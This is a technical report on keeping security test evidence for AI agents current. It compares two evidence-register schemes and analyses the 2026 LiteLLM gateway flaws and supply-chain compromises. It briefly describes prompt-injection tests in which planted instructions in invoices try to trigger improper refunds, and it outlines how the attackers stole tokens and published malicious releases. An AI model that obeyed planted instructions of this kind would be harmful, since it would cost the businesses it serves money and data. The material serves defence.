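The table works only for dependencies that the team has declared, so Srivastava treats an undeclared dependency as a defect in the record. If a team declares no dependencies for a result, nobody can show that a change left the result unaffected, so any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

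This rule is sensible, but it applies only to empty records. If the team lists the model and the gateway for its injection test but forgets the document store, the rule does not apply, and a major change to the store has no effect on the recorded result. An almost complete record can be more dangerous than a blank one because nothing shows that a component is missing. The team can find omissions by checking whether the result depends on each component in the inventory and writing down "no" where it does not.

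A team should also judge the size of each change by how it could affect the claim they tested. The labels "patch", "minor" and "major" in software version numbers are a poor guide to security, because they usually indicate whether an update will break other developers' programs. If an engineer classed the higher refund limit as a patch, the test of the limit would get only a review, when it should become invalid.

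### Two changes and three test results

Suppose the company has three test results. In the false-invoice test, testers uploaded invoices containing planted instructions and counted improper refunds. In the refund-limit test, they bypassed the model and sent requests above $200 straight to the payment service, and none went through. In the break-in test, they attacked the gateway's machine and tried to steal the key to the model provider's account.

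One week, the provider releases a major update to the model and the gateway's maintainers release a patch. Srivastava's list of component kinds does not include software packages, so the company has added that kind to cover the gateway.

| Test result | Dependence on model | Dependence on gateway | Major model update | Gateway patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices | Critical | Relevant | Invalid | No effect |
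| Refund limit | Peripheral | None | Review | No effect |
| Break-in | None | Critical | No effect | Review |

The model is a critical dependency for the false-invoice result, which depends on whether the model follows a planted instruction. A major change to a critical dependency invalidates the result. The model is a peripheral dependency for the refund-limit result, so a person reviews whether the new model could send the payment service a kind of request the testers did not try. The break-in result does not depend on the model.

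The patch matters most to the break-in result, so somebody reads the release notes and checks that the new version has not introduced another way to break in. Using the table reduces the work to one new test and two reviews, compared with six test runs if all three tests were repeated after each change.

The saving depends on the team's declarations, which are open to dispute. R-BED includes its own invented refund agent, with a similar test of forced over-limit refunds. Srivastava marks the model as critical to that test's result, so a major model update invalidates the result, whereas the refund company would only review it. The company can argue that its server rejects large refunds whatever the model writes. But a new model might behave in ways the old one never did, for example by splitting a $300 refund into two payments of $150. That would not strictly break the limit, but it would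 defeat its purpose. The company's choice seems reasonable if its claim covers only single payments and a different test covers split ones.

The "no effect" for the gateway patch is more worrying, because a patch can alter how the gateway passes on the company's instructions. If the team had marked the gateway as critical to the false-invoice result, the patch would have led to a review. When a team cannot decide between two labels, the stricter one is safer, and for a patch it usually requires only a short review.

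### When nobody knows what changed

Koch's proposal, published in September 2026, covers software, firmware and circuit-board engineering that involves AI agents. Like Srivastava, Koch wants each piece of evidence to come with a list of what would undermine it. Dependencies can include source code, requirements, tools, models, datasets and hardware. After a change, an assessment gives one of four results: "unchanged", "revalidation required", "stale" or "unknown".

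A team can reuse evidence only if the answer is "unchanged" and its list of dependencies is complete. For higher-risk work, the team must recheck more if the list is incomplete. This deals with the forgotten document store better than R-BED does, because the team must show that it has listed everything.

The "unknown" answer is also useful when a model provider announces "quality improvements" without giving details. Under R-BED, the refund company has to class such an update as a patch, minor or major, and will probably guess. The company can answer "unknown" under Koch's scheme, but then it cannot reuse the old result.

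A team that followed this scheme strictly might never be able to reuse a result, because a company can rarely prove that it has listed every dependency, and it might always have to answer "unknown" for a hosted model that it cannot pin to a fixed version. Koch's paper also has no equivalent of R-BED's table, so a team would need its own rules for choosing between the answers. R-BED is easier to apply, and a team could improve it by adding "unknown" as a fourth size of change and treating it as major until somebody finds out more.

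### Neither scheme has been proven in use

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested R-BED empirically and describes its default table as illustrative. The published software package does not include the register. A separate script applies the table to the paper's invented refund agent, but this shows only that the rules give consistent answers.

Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that trained reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence more often than chance, and that teams could complete the records at an acceptable cost. The paper reports no results for any of them. Keeping a register for three tests is probably easy, but at a bank with hundreds of agents, the records might go out of date faster than the tests do.

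Koch's reference code passes its own tests on prepared scenarios, but these tests do not show that the scheme catches out-of-date evidence in real projects. Koch proposes a field study to find out. For now, the case for either scheme rests on the reasoning that a team that has written down what a result depends on is better able to notice when the result no longer holds than a team that relies on memory.

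### Small changes that add up

R-BED's table applies to one change at a time. The gateway is marked as relevant to the false-invoice result, so a single patch to it doesn't change that result's status. If the company patches the gateway every week, the register will still list the result as current after 52 patches, although the gateway may be very different from the one the testers used.

Marking the gateway as critical would help only partly. Somebody would review every patch, but would probably compare this week's version with last week's and find little difference each time. Comparing the current version with the pinned one is better, because the pinned version is the one the testers attacked.

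Changes that are harmless on their own can also combine to affect a result. For example, a patch to the gateway, a small edit to the company's instructions and a reworded tool description might together make the agent more likely to trust an invoice. Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED does not model this and advises organisations to limit cumulative change. The company could, for example, treat every fifth patch to anything a result depends on as a minor change. Srivastava gives no data for choosing the number, so any initial limit would be a guess.

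Expiry dates offer some protection in the meantime. In R-BED's illustrative defaults, permission to operate lasts at most 90 days for systems with the highest monitoring priority and 365 days for those with the lowest. A system patched weekly would accumulate about 12 patches before a 90-day permission expired and about 52 before a 365-day one did. Renewal is a natural time to compare every pin with the live system.

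### What attackers know

Srivastava lists the kinds of component as model, prompt, tool, permission, retrieval source, memory, workflow, data, and the configuration of controls and monitoring. All of them belong to the system or its operation. If criminals invent a new kind of false invoice, none of these components has changed, so there is no change to look up in the table. Koch's list of dependencies also omits attackers' knowledge.

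Srivastava recognises that attackers who adapt can invalidate evidence. The register has a separate field for invalidation triggers, where a team can list other events that would undermine a result. For the false-invoice test, the company might write, "Retest if a customer-service agent anywhere is fooled by a kind of document we did not try." To apply that condition, the company needs to know which kinds it tried, so it should store a dated copy of the test invoices next to the pins.

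The company also needs a retest condition for newly published flaws in the gateway. The SBOM will show that the company runs the affected version, but the gateway will not have changed. The company could add this condition to the break-in result: "Retest if anyone publishes a serious flaw in the pinned version or its libraries."

R-BED requires teams to fill in this field only for evidence about high-consequence claims, where the harm would be severe or irreversible. In Srivastava's refund example, an unauthorised refund counts as moderate and partly reversible. A team could therefore follow the rules and still leave the field blank for its refund tests, and there would then be no way for a new attack to be reflected in the register. The refund company should fill in the field for every security test, however small the possible loss.

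## New vulnerabilities and updates in software dependencies

It is hard to apply a register condition such as "retest if anyone publishes a serious flaw in the pinned version". Notices of the same flaw appear in different databases weeks apart, and many concern code that the company does not run or that no attacker can reach. Someone has to review each notice before deciding whether to patch, retest, do both or do neither.

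LiteLLM is a real open-source program that, like the refund company's gateway, passes requests to many model providers and stores the keys to their accounts. Two serious flaws in it became public in April 2026. CVE-2026-42208 let an attacker with no account read the gateway's database through SQL injection, in which the attacker hides database commands inside a value that the program copies into a query. CVE-2026-42271 let anyone with a valid key to the gateway, however limited, run commands on its machine.

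Six systems help a company deal with notices like these:

| System | What it provides |
|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | A shared identifier for a published flaw, with the product and versions it affects |
| VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) | A supplier's statement on whether a flaw affects one of its products |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
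| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | An estimate of how likely attackers are to use the flaw in the next 30 days |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list | Flaws that CISA knows attackers have used |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | A decision tree that turns a few facts about a flaw into a priority |

### Publication and the 36 hours

SC Media reported that attackers exploited the SQL injection flaw within 36 hours of disclosure. The figure comes from *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), a report by the head of threat research at the security company Sysdig, and depends on which publication counts as the disclosure.

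| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM's maintainers published an advisory on the project's own page |
| 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub added the advisory to its global database |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw |
| 8 May | The CVE record came out, and CISA put the flaw on its list |
| 29 June | The Python packaging community's database added the flaw |

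The 36 hours and seven minutes run from GitHub's database entry to the first attempt. The maintainers had published their own advisory five days and seven hours before that attempt. Clark uses the later date because automated alerts draw on GitHub's database. That fairly measures how long most defenders had, but attackers could read the maintainers' advisory too, so they may have needed the full five days.

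"Exploited" is also a strong word for what Sysdig saw, which was an attempt to read the three database tables that hold the gateway's keys and settings. Clark did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards and does not count the episode as a confirmed compromise.

The last two dates matter more for a company choosing which feeds to watch. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* dates both the CVE's publication and CISA's listing to 8 May, 12 days after the first attempt. A company that relied only on the Python database, whose entry appears in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-391* (2026), would have waited two months. Somebody should follow the maintainers' own advisories for a component as exposed as a gateway. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write that they released the fix before publishing their advisory, so readers could act on it at once.

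### Matching the notice to the inventory

The next step is to find out whether the company runs an affected version. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an entry in a public database that scanning tools can read, lists the SQL injection flaw in versions from 1.81.16 up to but not including 1.83.7. It also gives the flaw's identifiers in two other databases, so a scanner can combine the three notices into one alert.

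The command flaw goes back further, to version 1.74.2, according to its official CVE record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026). A company running version 1.80 would therefore have had the command flaw but not the SQL injection flaw. It could not have determined this from an inventory that listed LiteLLM without a version number.

Matching is harder when LiteLLM comes inside another supplier's product, and VEX statements are meant to help with this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) marks its products as not affected by the SQL injection flaw because none used a vulnerable version. But Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) marks parts of its OpenShift AI platform as affected by the command flaw. One of these parts connects the platform to garak, a tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, so the flaw was in software that a company might use for its own retests. Red Hat released a corrected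 package for that part on 22 June, about two months after the notice became public.

A VEX statement needs careful reading. In Red Hat's entry for the command flaw, the written summary names Ansible Automation Platform as a product that includes the vulnerable software, but the product list marks both Ansible chatbot packages as not affected. A person who read only the summary would reach a different conclusion from a program that read only the list. A supplier also cannot know how a customer has configured the product.

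CVE records and VEX statements work better for a gateway than for a hosted model, because the model may have no version number for a scanner to match. A model's tendency to accept false invoices as genuine may also not be tied to a particular product version.

The inventory can also be incomplete. Clark warns that application teams often set up AI gateways without a security review, and a scanner that checks only the official inventory will miss those gateways.

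### Whether an attacker can reach the flaw

A flaw is reachable if the flawed code can run, or an attacker can get to it, in this system. Anyone who could send a request to a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway could try the SQL injection. A customer typing into the refund agent's chat window could not, because the attack goes in the part of the request that carries the gateway key, which the company's own server fills in. If only that server can connect to the gateway, an outsider would first have to break into the company's network.

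A single setting can determine whether a vulnerability is exploitable. SC Media reported that the maintainers advised teams that could not upgrade immediately to turn off the gateway's error logs, which closed the path to the vulnerable query. The protection lasts only until an engineer turns the logs back on to investigate a fault, so the company should add that setting to its pins.

A package can also be present without ever running, or be missing. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM said its gateway was unaffected because it contacts Mistral directly and never loads that package. This reachability argument is strong because anyone can check it in the source code.

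An attacker's lack of access is a weaker reason to put off an update, because a flaw disclosed later may provide that access. Attackers needed a valid key to exploit LiteLLM's command flaw, so a company whose keys were all in trusted hands might have put off the update. LiteLLM later disclosed another flaw that, in some configurations, let outsiders reach protected management functions without a key. An attacker could combine the two flaws to run commands on the machine without a key. A company that had recorded the command flaw as "unreachable" would have had to reassess it, even though nothing in its system had changed.

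Agents make reachability harder to judge from source code, because the model chooses which tools to call and what to send them. A flaw in a tool that ordinary conversations never use may still be reachable if a planted instruction can cause the model to call it. The refund company can check this by planting such instructions in a test copy and watching which tools the agent calls.

### Severity and evidence of exploitation

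CVSS scores describe how bad a flaw could be in general. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) gives the SQL injection flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4. NIST's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail* lists 8.7 for the command flaw. None of these scores reflects whether a company's gateway faces the internet.

The 9.3 also doesn't reflect the main danger of this flaw, which is that a thief could use the stored keys on the model providers' accounts. Clark compares the possible damage to the takeover of a cloud account. Version 4 rates harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately, and GitHub, which supplied the score, entered "none" for all harm to other systems. For AI components that hold keys or control tools, a company should therefore work out for itself what an attacker could do next.

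EPSS estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited rather than how severe it is. Thrunt's *BerriAI LiteLLM SQL Injection Vulnerability* (2026) gives the SQL injection flaw an EPSS probability of 57% on 8 June, higher than for about 98% of flaws. CISA had already listed the flaw as exploited a month earlier. EPSS scores only flaws with a published CVE, so it could not have helped in late April, when the first exploitation attempts took place.

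CISA's list is better evidence because it records attacks instead of predicting them, but CISA adds flaws late. According to GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026), the advisory for the command flaw was public on 25 April, 44 days before CISA listed it on 8 June. A company should act quickly when CISA lists a flaw, but should not take a flaw's absence from the list as a sign that it is safe.

SSVC combines this kind of evidence with facts about the company's own system. In June CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells US federal agencies which flaws to fix first. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the four questions behind it:

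- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Would the attack give them partial or total control?

CISA answers that attackers cannot reliably automate exploitation of the command flaw and that the flaw gives them total control. The deadline then depends on the other two questions.

| | Before CISA listed the flaw | After CISA listed it |
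|---|---|---|
| Gateway closed to the public | Fix at the next scheduled upgrade | Fix within 14 days |
| Gateway open to the public | Fix within 14 days | Fix within 3 days and check for a break-in |

This is more useful than a severity score because the same flaw gets a different priority in different systems. But an agency needs all four answers, and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that only 45.8% of CVEs have CISA's SSVC assessments. For the rest, agencies have to judge automation and impact themselves. "Total control" refers to control of the vulnerable software, and an attacker with only partial control of a tool might still send the refund agent false order records. None of the possible outcomes is a retest, so a company has to decide separately when to retest.

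### Patch, retest or neither

Suppose someone publicly reports that version 4.2.1 of the refund company's gateway, the version its testers attacked, has a flaw like LiteLLM's SQL injection. If the company had already moved to a version without the flaw, it would only need to record the notice and check whether anyone had got in while the old version was running.

If the company still runs version 4.2.1 but only the agent's server can connect to the gateway, it should patch in its normal cycle. It should also try to connect to the gateway from outside, because the delay is acceptable only if that connection fails.

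If outsiders can reach the gateway, the company should patch it immediately and then repeat the break-in test. The earlier testers failed to steal the provider key, but they did not know about this flaw, so their result is no longer evidence that an intruder would fail. The refund-limit result still holds because it concerns the payment service. The false-invoice result also holds, unless an intruder could have changed the instructions that pass through the gateway.

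### Why a patch does not settle the matter

An intruder may have exploited the flaw before the patch. Clark advises operators to treat any vulnerable gateway that was open to the internet as compromised, and to replace every key stored in it. Dholakia and Jaffer recommend the milder step of searching the database's query history for signs of the attack. Clark's approach is safer because a stolen key keeps working after the patch, and a company with incomplete logs cannot rule out theft.

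According to Inside Privacy's summary, CISA advises collecting evidence from the machine's memory before applying critical patches, because that evidence disappears when the machine loses power. An engineer who patches and restarts the gateway first may destroy the best record of what an intruder did.

The patch also changes the system. In a notice about a related command flaw, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain that their fix allows only users with an administrator's role to use some functions for connecting tools. The restriction is deliberate, but anything that relied on an ordinary key for those functions will stop working, and any earlier test of what an ordinary key could do is out of date.

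Updates often contain changes beyond the security fix. LiteLLM fixed the SQL injection flaw in version 1.83.7, but its maintainers recommended 1.83.10, so companies that followed the advice also received any other changes made between the two versions. LiteLLM later issued another security patch for the 1.83.10 line to strengthen protection against the flaw that let outsiders past the key check. An update can also be malicious, as when LiteLLM's release system signed and published a tampered version in October 2026.

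These possibilities call for different checks:

| Possibility | What the refund company should do |
|---|---|
| The patch did not close the flaw | Try the published attack, in a harmless form, on a patched test copy |
| Somebody got in before the patch | Search the logs and the model provider's bills, replace the keys, confirm that the old keys no longer work, and compare the settings with the pins |
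| The update changed the agent's behaviour | Run ordinary refund requests and a sample of the false invoices through the new gateway |
| The update brought in a new flaw | Scan the new version and its libraries, then repeat the parts of the break-in test that involve changed code |

Only the second row covers what has already happened, and no retest can replace it. A patched gateway could withstand every attack in the other three rows while a thief was still using the company's model account.

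### How many notices arrive, and how fast attackers use them

The number of CVEs submitted each year rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST added details such as severity scores and product lists to almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025 and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

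Since 15 April 2026, NIST has promptly added details such as the list of affected products to CVE records only for priority flaws, which include those in software that the US federal government uses. The CVE record for a flaw in a little-known AI library may now lack the product list that some scanners use for matching. A company that uses such libraries should check that its scanner has other sources for this information.

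Submissions do not show how many flaws attackers go on to use. Any share calculated from CISA's list of exploited flaws would be too low, because CISA adds a flaw only after it has evidence of attacks, and some attacks go unnoticed.

Evidence on how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities is also limited. Clark told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 and now take hours, but Sysdig sells products that detect attacks. The LiteLLM case shows only how fast one attacker moved. This evidence is still enough to rule out a process in which somebody reads new notices once a month.

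AI probably contributes to both trends, though nobody has measured by how much in these cases. CISA warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. In the LiteLLM case, Clark saw the attacker quickly correct the name of a database table, and suggests that the attacker had either studied LiteLLM's code or used a language model. On the defenders' side, the security firm Trail of Bits examined LiteLLM's code in late 2026 under a programme it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM announced a series of security fixes over the following three to four weeks.

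A rule that required a retest on every notice would therefore fail, because at 115 notices a day the refund company would spend all its time testing for flaws in software it does not own. Even a rule limited to its own components could require too many tests. LiteLLM alone had at least six published flaws in 2026 before the Trail of Bits fixes, and each would have required a full break-in test.

A better rule would require a retest only when the flawed component is in the inventory, an attacker could reach the flaw, and a recorded test result depends on that component. When a supplier announces a series of fixes, the company can install each one as it arrives, run the short checks after each, and repeat the full break-in test only after the last one. Until then, it would have to accept that the old break-in result gives little assurance.

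LiteLLM has also begun to send fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry before it publishes the flaws, because it argues that attackers can use AI agents to work out an attack from a public patch. Teams that use the registry may install a fix before there is a public advisory for a scanner to match, so their retesting rule should treat a private security release as a trigger. Teams without access will learn of the flaw when attackers do, and may have only hours to respond.

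## Security incidents at suppliers

A supplier incident is a security breach or tampering at an organisation that provides a dependency. Afterwards, customers can no longer assume that the supplier's releases are genuine, that its credentials are secret or that it has kept their data private. A notice about a vulnerability, which is a mistake in a product, usually lists the affected versions and a fix. After a supplier incident, customers may have no version number to search for, because an intruder can copy their records without changing any software. The supplier may need days to work out what the intruder did, and its first explanation may be wrong.

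A system that outsiders cannot reach may not need a patch immediately, but being unreachable gives it less protection against a malicious release. Even if no outsider can connect to the refund company's gateway, the gateway's maintainers may publish a release that contains an attacker's code. The company then installs that code itself, and the code can send out whatever it finds.

LiteLLM, the real gateway with the serious flaws of April 2026, suffered two supplier incidents that year.

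### The March compromise

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that assembles and tests each release, used an open-source security scanner called Trivy. According to Akamai, a group known as TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's project to steal an access token. About three weeks later, on 19 March, the group used the token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that other projects use to run Trivy. Any pipeline that ran the component while the malicious code was in place appears to have exposed its passwords and keys to the group.

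PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to a token exposed through Trivy. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public repository from which Python programmers download packages. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaffer write that the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a domain whose name closely resembled LiteLLM's.

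People responding that day had incomplete information. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a post by the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, initially covered only version 1.82.8. FutureSearch added 1.82.7 at 12:30 UTC, so a company that had already searched its machines for 1.82.8 would have had to search again. At 13:03, FutureSearch reported that the project owner's account had closed the public discussion of the problem and that attackers had very likely taken over the account. Customers therefore could not rely on the usual place to ask the maintainers what was happening. Schaumann (2026) sent the formal advisory to a public security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* on 25 March, more than a day after PyPI blocked the packages.

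Nobody knows exactly how many organisations lost credentials. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a count of 46,996 downloads, but one build pipeline can download a package many times. In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK pieced these figures together from stolen data that the attackers had left in public, according to paddo (2026) in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says only that the releases "may have" exposed these organisations' credentials. A company that waited for such estimates before replacing its keys would have left any stolen keys usable for five months.

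### The October compromise

The maintainers published their final account of the October attack two days after it happened. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of LiteLLM's platform for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

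On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed the token to propose code changes. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do, so the attacker gained control of every repository. The attacker also obtained two other engineers' tokens by running workflows that printed stored secrets.

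The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a malicious repository. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed this requirement to speed up releases, letting any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

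| Time on 21 October (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 11:40 | LiteLLM's pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0 |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM noticed |
| 13:23 | The PyPI release became unavailable |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finished removing the Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the gateway |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials |

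*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports research by the cloud security company Wiz into an attack on users of LiteLLM. The attacker was checking which AI models the stolen accounts could use, probably to run models at the victims' expense. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to it.

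*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reported on 22 October that LiteLLM at first suspected a recently patched vulnerability in its own gateway. That would have concerned every company with a similar gateway open to the internet, and would have been a good reason to repeat a break-in test. According to the final account, the attacker had used a valid key, so that reason no longer applied. A company that records a supplier incident should therefore write down which explanation it acted on, and review its decision if the supplier corrects that explanation.

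### Whether a company "uses" a malicious package

In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's package, mistralai 2.4.6, in a coordinated campaign that affected more than 170 packages. According to LiteLLM, the malicious code ran only when a program imported (loaded) the package. LiteLLM's gateway never loaded it.

In that case, the company could answer "Do we use it?" by searching its source code for the import. The same search would have been misleading in October. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that version 1.107.0 added two files that Python runs every time it starts. If an engineer had installed LiteLLM for an experiment and forgotten about it, the malware would still have run when that engineer started an unrelated Python program.

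| Malicious version | What made the malware run | What a company needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 (March) | A program loaded the gateway code | Did anything load it? |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 (March) | Installing the package was enough | Did anyone install it? |
| mistralai 2.4.6 (May) | A program imported the package | Did anything import it? |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 (October) | Python started on the machine | Did anyone install it? |

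Willison (2026) describes the difference between the two March versions in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. A company will rarely know on the first day whether the malware runs only when the package is imported, so it should first ask whether anyone installed the package anywhere. It can narrow the search later if the malware does need an import.

The refund agent's software inventory may not show everywhere the company has LiteLLM installed. It lists what the running agent contains, but engineers also install packages on laptops and build servers, where the most powerful keys are often stored. The company might also have LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages install it automatically. Willison reports that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM in March did not restrict its version in a way that would have excluded the malicious releases.

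An inventory of finished software can also miss the tools used to build it. Trivy scanned LiteLLM's code but was not a component of the gateway, so even a complete component list would have omitted it.

### Pinned versions

In March, Dholakia and Jaffer reported that customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because its build pinned its dependencies to fixed versions. In October, a company that pinned LiteLLM itself to an exact earlier version was also safe. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, lists the affected users as those who installed from PyPI without pinning the version, and those who ran Docker images under labels such as "latest" during the attack.

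Pinning a dependency protects a company only if nobody can change what the pin points to. Projects that had pinned Trivy to a version label still received malicious code in March, because the attackers had moved the labels to point to that code. Pinning to a cryptographic hash would have prevented this.

Pins also don't protect a company that chooses to upgrade while a malicious release is available. PyPI users and maintainers discovered both malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them. But the wait would also delay urgent security fixes unless somebody approved them separately, and an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

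Pinning the gateway's version mainly helps the refund company decide quickly whether to retest it. If the company can show that the gateway stayed on version 4.2.1 throughout an attack and that the files still match their recorded hash, it can keep its old test results. Otherwise, it has to assume the malicious version ran.

### Signed releases

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. Checking for one might have exposed an upload like the one in March, which bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline. In October, however, the pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so the signature was valid. A company that skipped a review because the signature check had passed would have installed the malware.

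Comparing a release with the project's public source code is a better check in this situation. LiteLLM did this for its older releases after the March attack. A careful comparison should have found both incidents, because the malicious code in March was in the PyPI packages but not in the public code, and the pipeline in October took its code from a different repository. However, this takes more work than checking a signature, and compiled files are hard to compare with source code.

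Suppliers also change how they sign releases after an incident. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and in November started signing releases without a stored key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not by itself stop an attacker who controls the pipeline from signing malicious releases. An update process that still trusts only the old key will reject genuine new releases, and an engineer in a hurry might turn the check off. Companies should record the expected key or signing method with their other pins and treat a change to it as a reason for review.

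### Repairs after an earlier incident

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Penligent lists isolated build environments, a separation between testing and release, and a PyPI feature that reduces the need for long-lived publishing credentials. These changes were sensible because the attacker had used a stolen token to publish directly.

They made the October attack harder but did not prevent it. The attack began with a forgotten key in an experimental project outside the release process. The attacker failed to get the first change approved and had to switch off the approval rules, which is more likely to attract attention. But someone with the organisation owner's token could override almost any rule on GitHub, and LiteLLM had weakened one of the most important rules that week.

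Customers had little chance of spotting the problem. On 8 September, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company's security controls worked over a period. By then, the exposed master key had been public for more than three months and still worked. An audit can show that a company has a process for revoking keys, but the auditor may not examine a key that the company has forgotten.

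A supplier's announcement that it has fixed the cause is therefore a weak reason to end a review. The refund company should keep checking new gateway releases more closely for some months after an incident. It could also ask which exposed credentials the supplier has replaced and who confirmed that the old ones no longer work. Those questions would have applied to LiteLLM's unrevoked key.

### A breach that changes no software

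In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for the site where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. An attacker had copied records about some of those developers, including names and email addresses. OpenAI said the records contained no chats, passwords or API keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

No one had altered OpenAI's models or any code that its customers ran. If the refund company had been among the affected customers, all its hashes would still have matched, and its tests of false invoices and refund limits would have been as valid as before.

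The breach would still have mattered for tests of the company's staff. A criminal who knows which engineer manages the company's OpenAI account can send that person a convincing message about a billing problem and ask for a password. If an earlier red-team exercise used only generic messages, its result is weak evidence of how staff would respond to messages with accurate personal details.

Stolen access tokens are more dangerous than stolen names because an attacker can use them without deceiving anyone. Between 10 and 21 October, LiteLLM's attacker held tokens but had not yet published anything. A customer that compared files every day during that period would have found nothing wrong, and would have had little reason to look because LiteLLM did not know about the intruder.

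### What to check and test afterwards

After a malicious release, the company should investigate and clean up before it repeats security tests. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that all credentials were exposed on every machine that installed one of the March versions. Investigators should look for ways the attacker could return and for unusual outbound traffic, even if the package is no longer there.

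If the company replaces its keys during the clean-up while the malware is still running, the malware can steal the new keys as well. According to the Korean summary, users should delete the malicious files before reinstalling a safe version, because installing over them may leave them in place. Building a new machine is even safer, because version 1.107.0 could load more tools from the attacker, and deleting the files named in a public report may not remove everything.

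| What happened | What to check first | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The company installed a malicious release | Installed files, logs, outbound connections and every credential the machine could reach | Whether old keys fail, whether the rebuilt machine can send data to an unknown address, and the full break-in test |
| The supplier published a malicious release that the company did not install | Installation records for servers, build machines and laptops | Whether the update process would have accepted the release |
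| Someone stole the supplier's credentials, but no malicious release is known | Recent releases against the public source code, and any access the supplier has to the company's systems | Whether the supplier's access allows more than it should |
| A service supplier exposed access tokens | Every action taken with those tokens | Whether the old tokens fail and the new ones have narrower permissions |
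| A service supplier exposed personal data | Which people and which details | Whether staff resist messages and calls that use those details |

Suppose the refund company ran a malicious gateway release for one day. The result of its break-in test no longer holds, because an attacker may already have the key that the testers failed to steal. The company should classify the release as a major update, since an unknown person wrote part of it. An engineer going by the version number might call it minor, and R-BED's table would then require only a review of the false-invoice result.

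What a thief can do with stolen credentials depends on which ones the machine held. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes malware that collected the model provider keys in the gateway's database, passwords saved in browsers and the credentials that cloud machines use to identify themselves. If the refund tool's credentials were on the same machine, a thief could request refunds from the payment service without going through the model. The $200 limit would still stop a single large refund, but 100 refunds of $199 would cost the company $19,900. The old refund-limit test would not have revealed this because it tried only requests above $200. Testers should use a test copy to send many small refunds with the credentials, from a machine that has no reason to issue refunds.

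Testers can check the gateway's isolation by running a harmless program on a copy of the gateway. The program tries to read the machine's cloud credentials and send a line of text to an unfamiliar domain. Both attempts should fail. The list of permitted destinations must contain exact names, because in both attacks the attackers used domains resembling LiteLLM's, which a person skimming the traffic could easily mistake for genuine ones.

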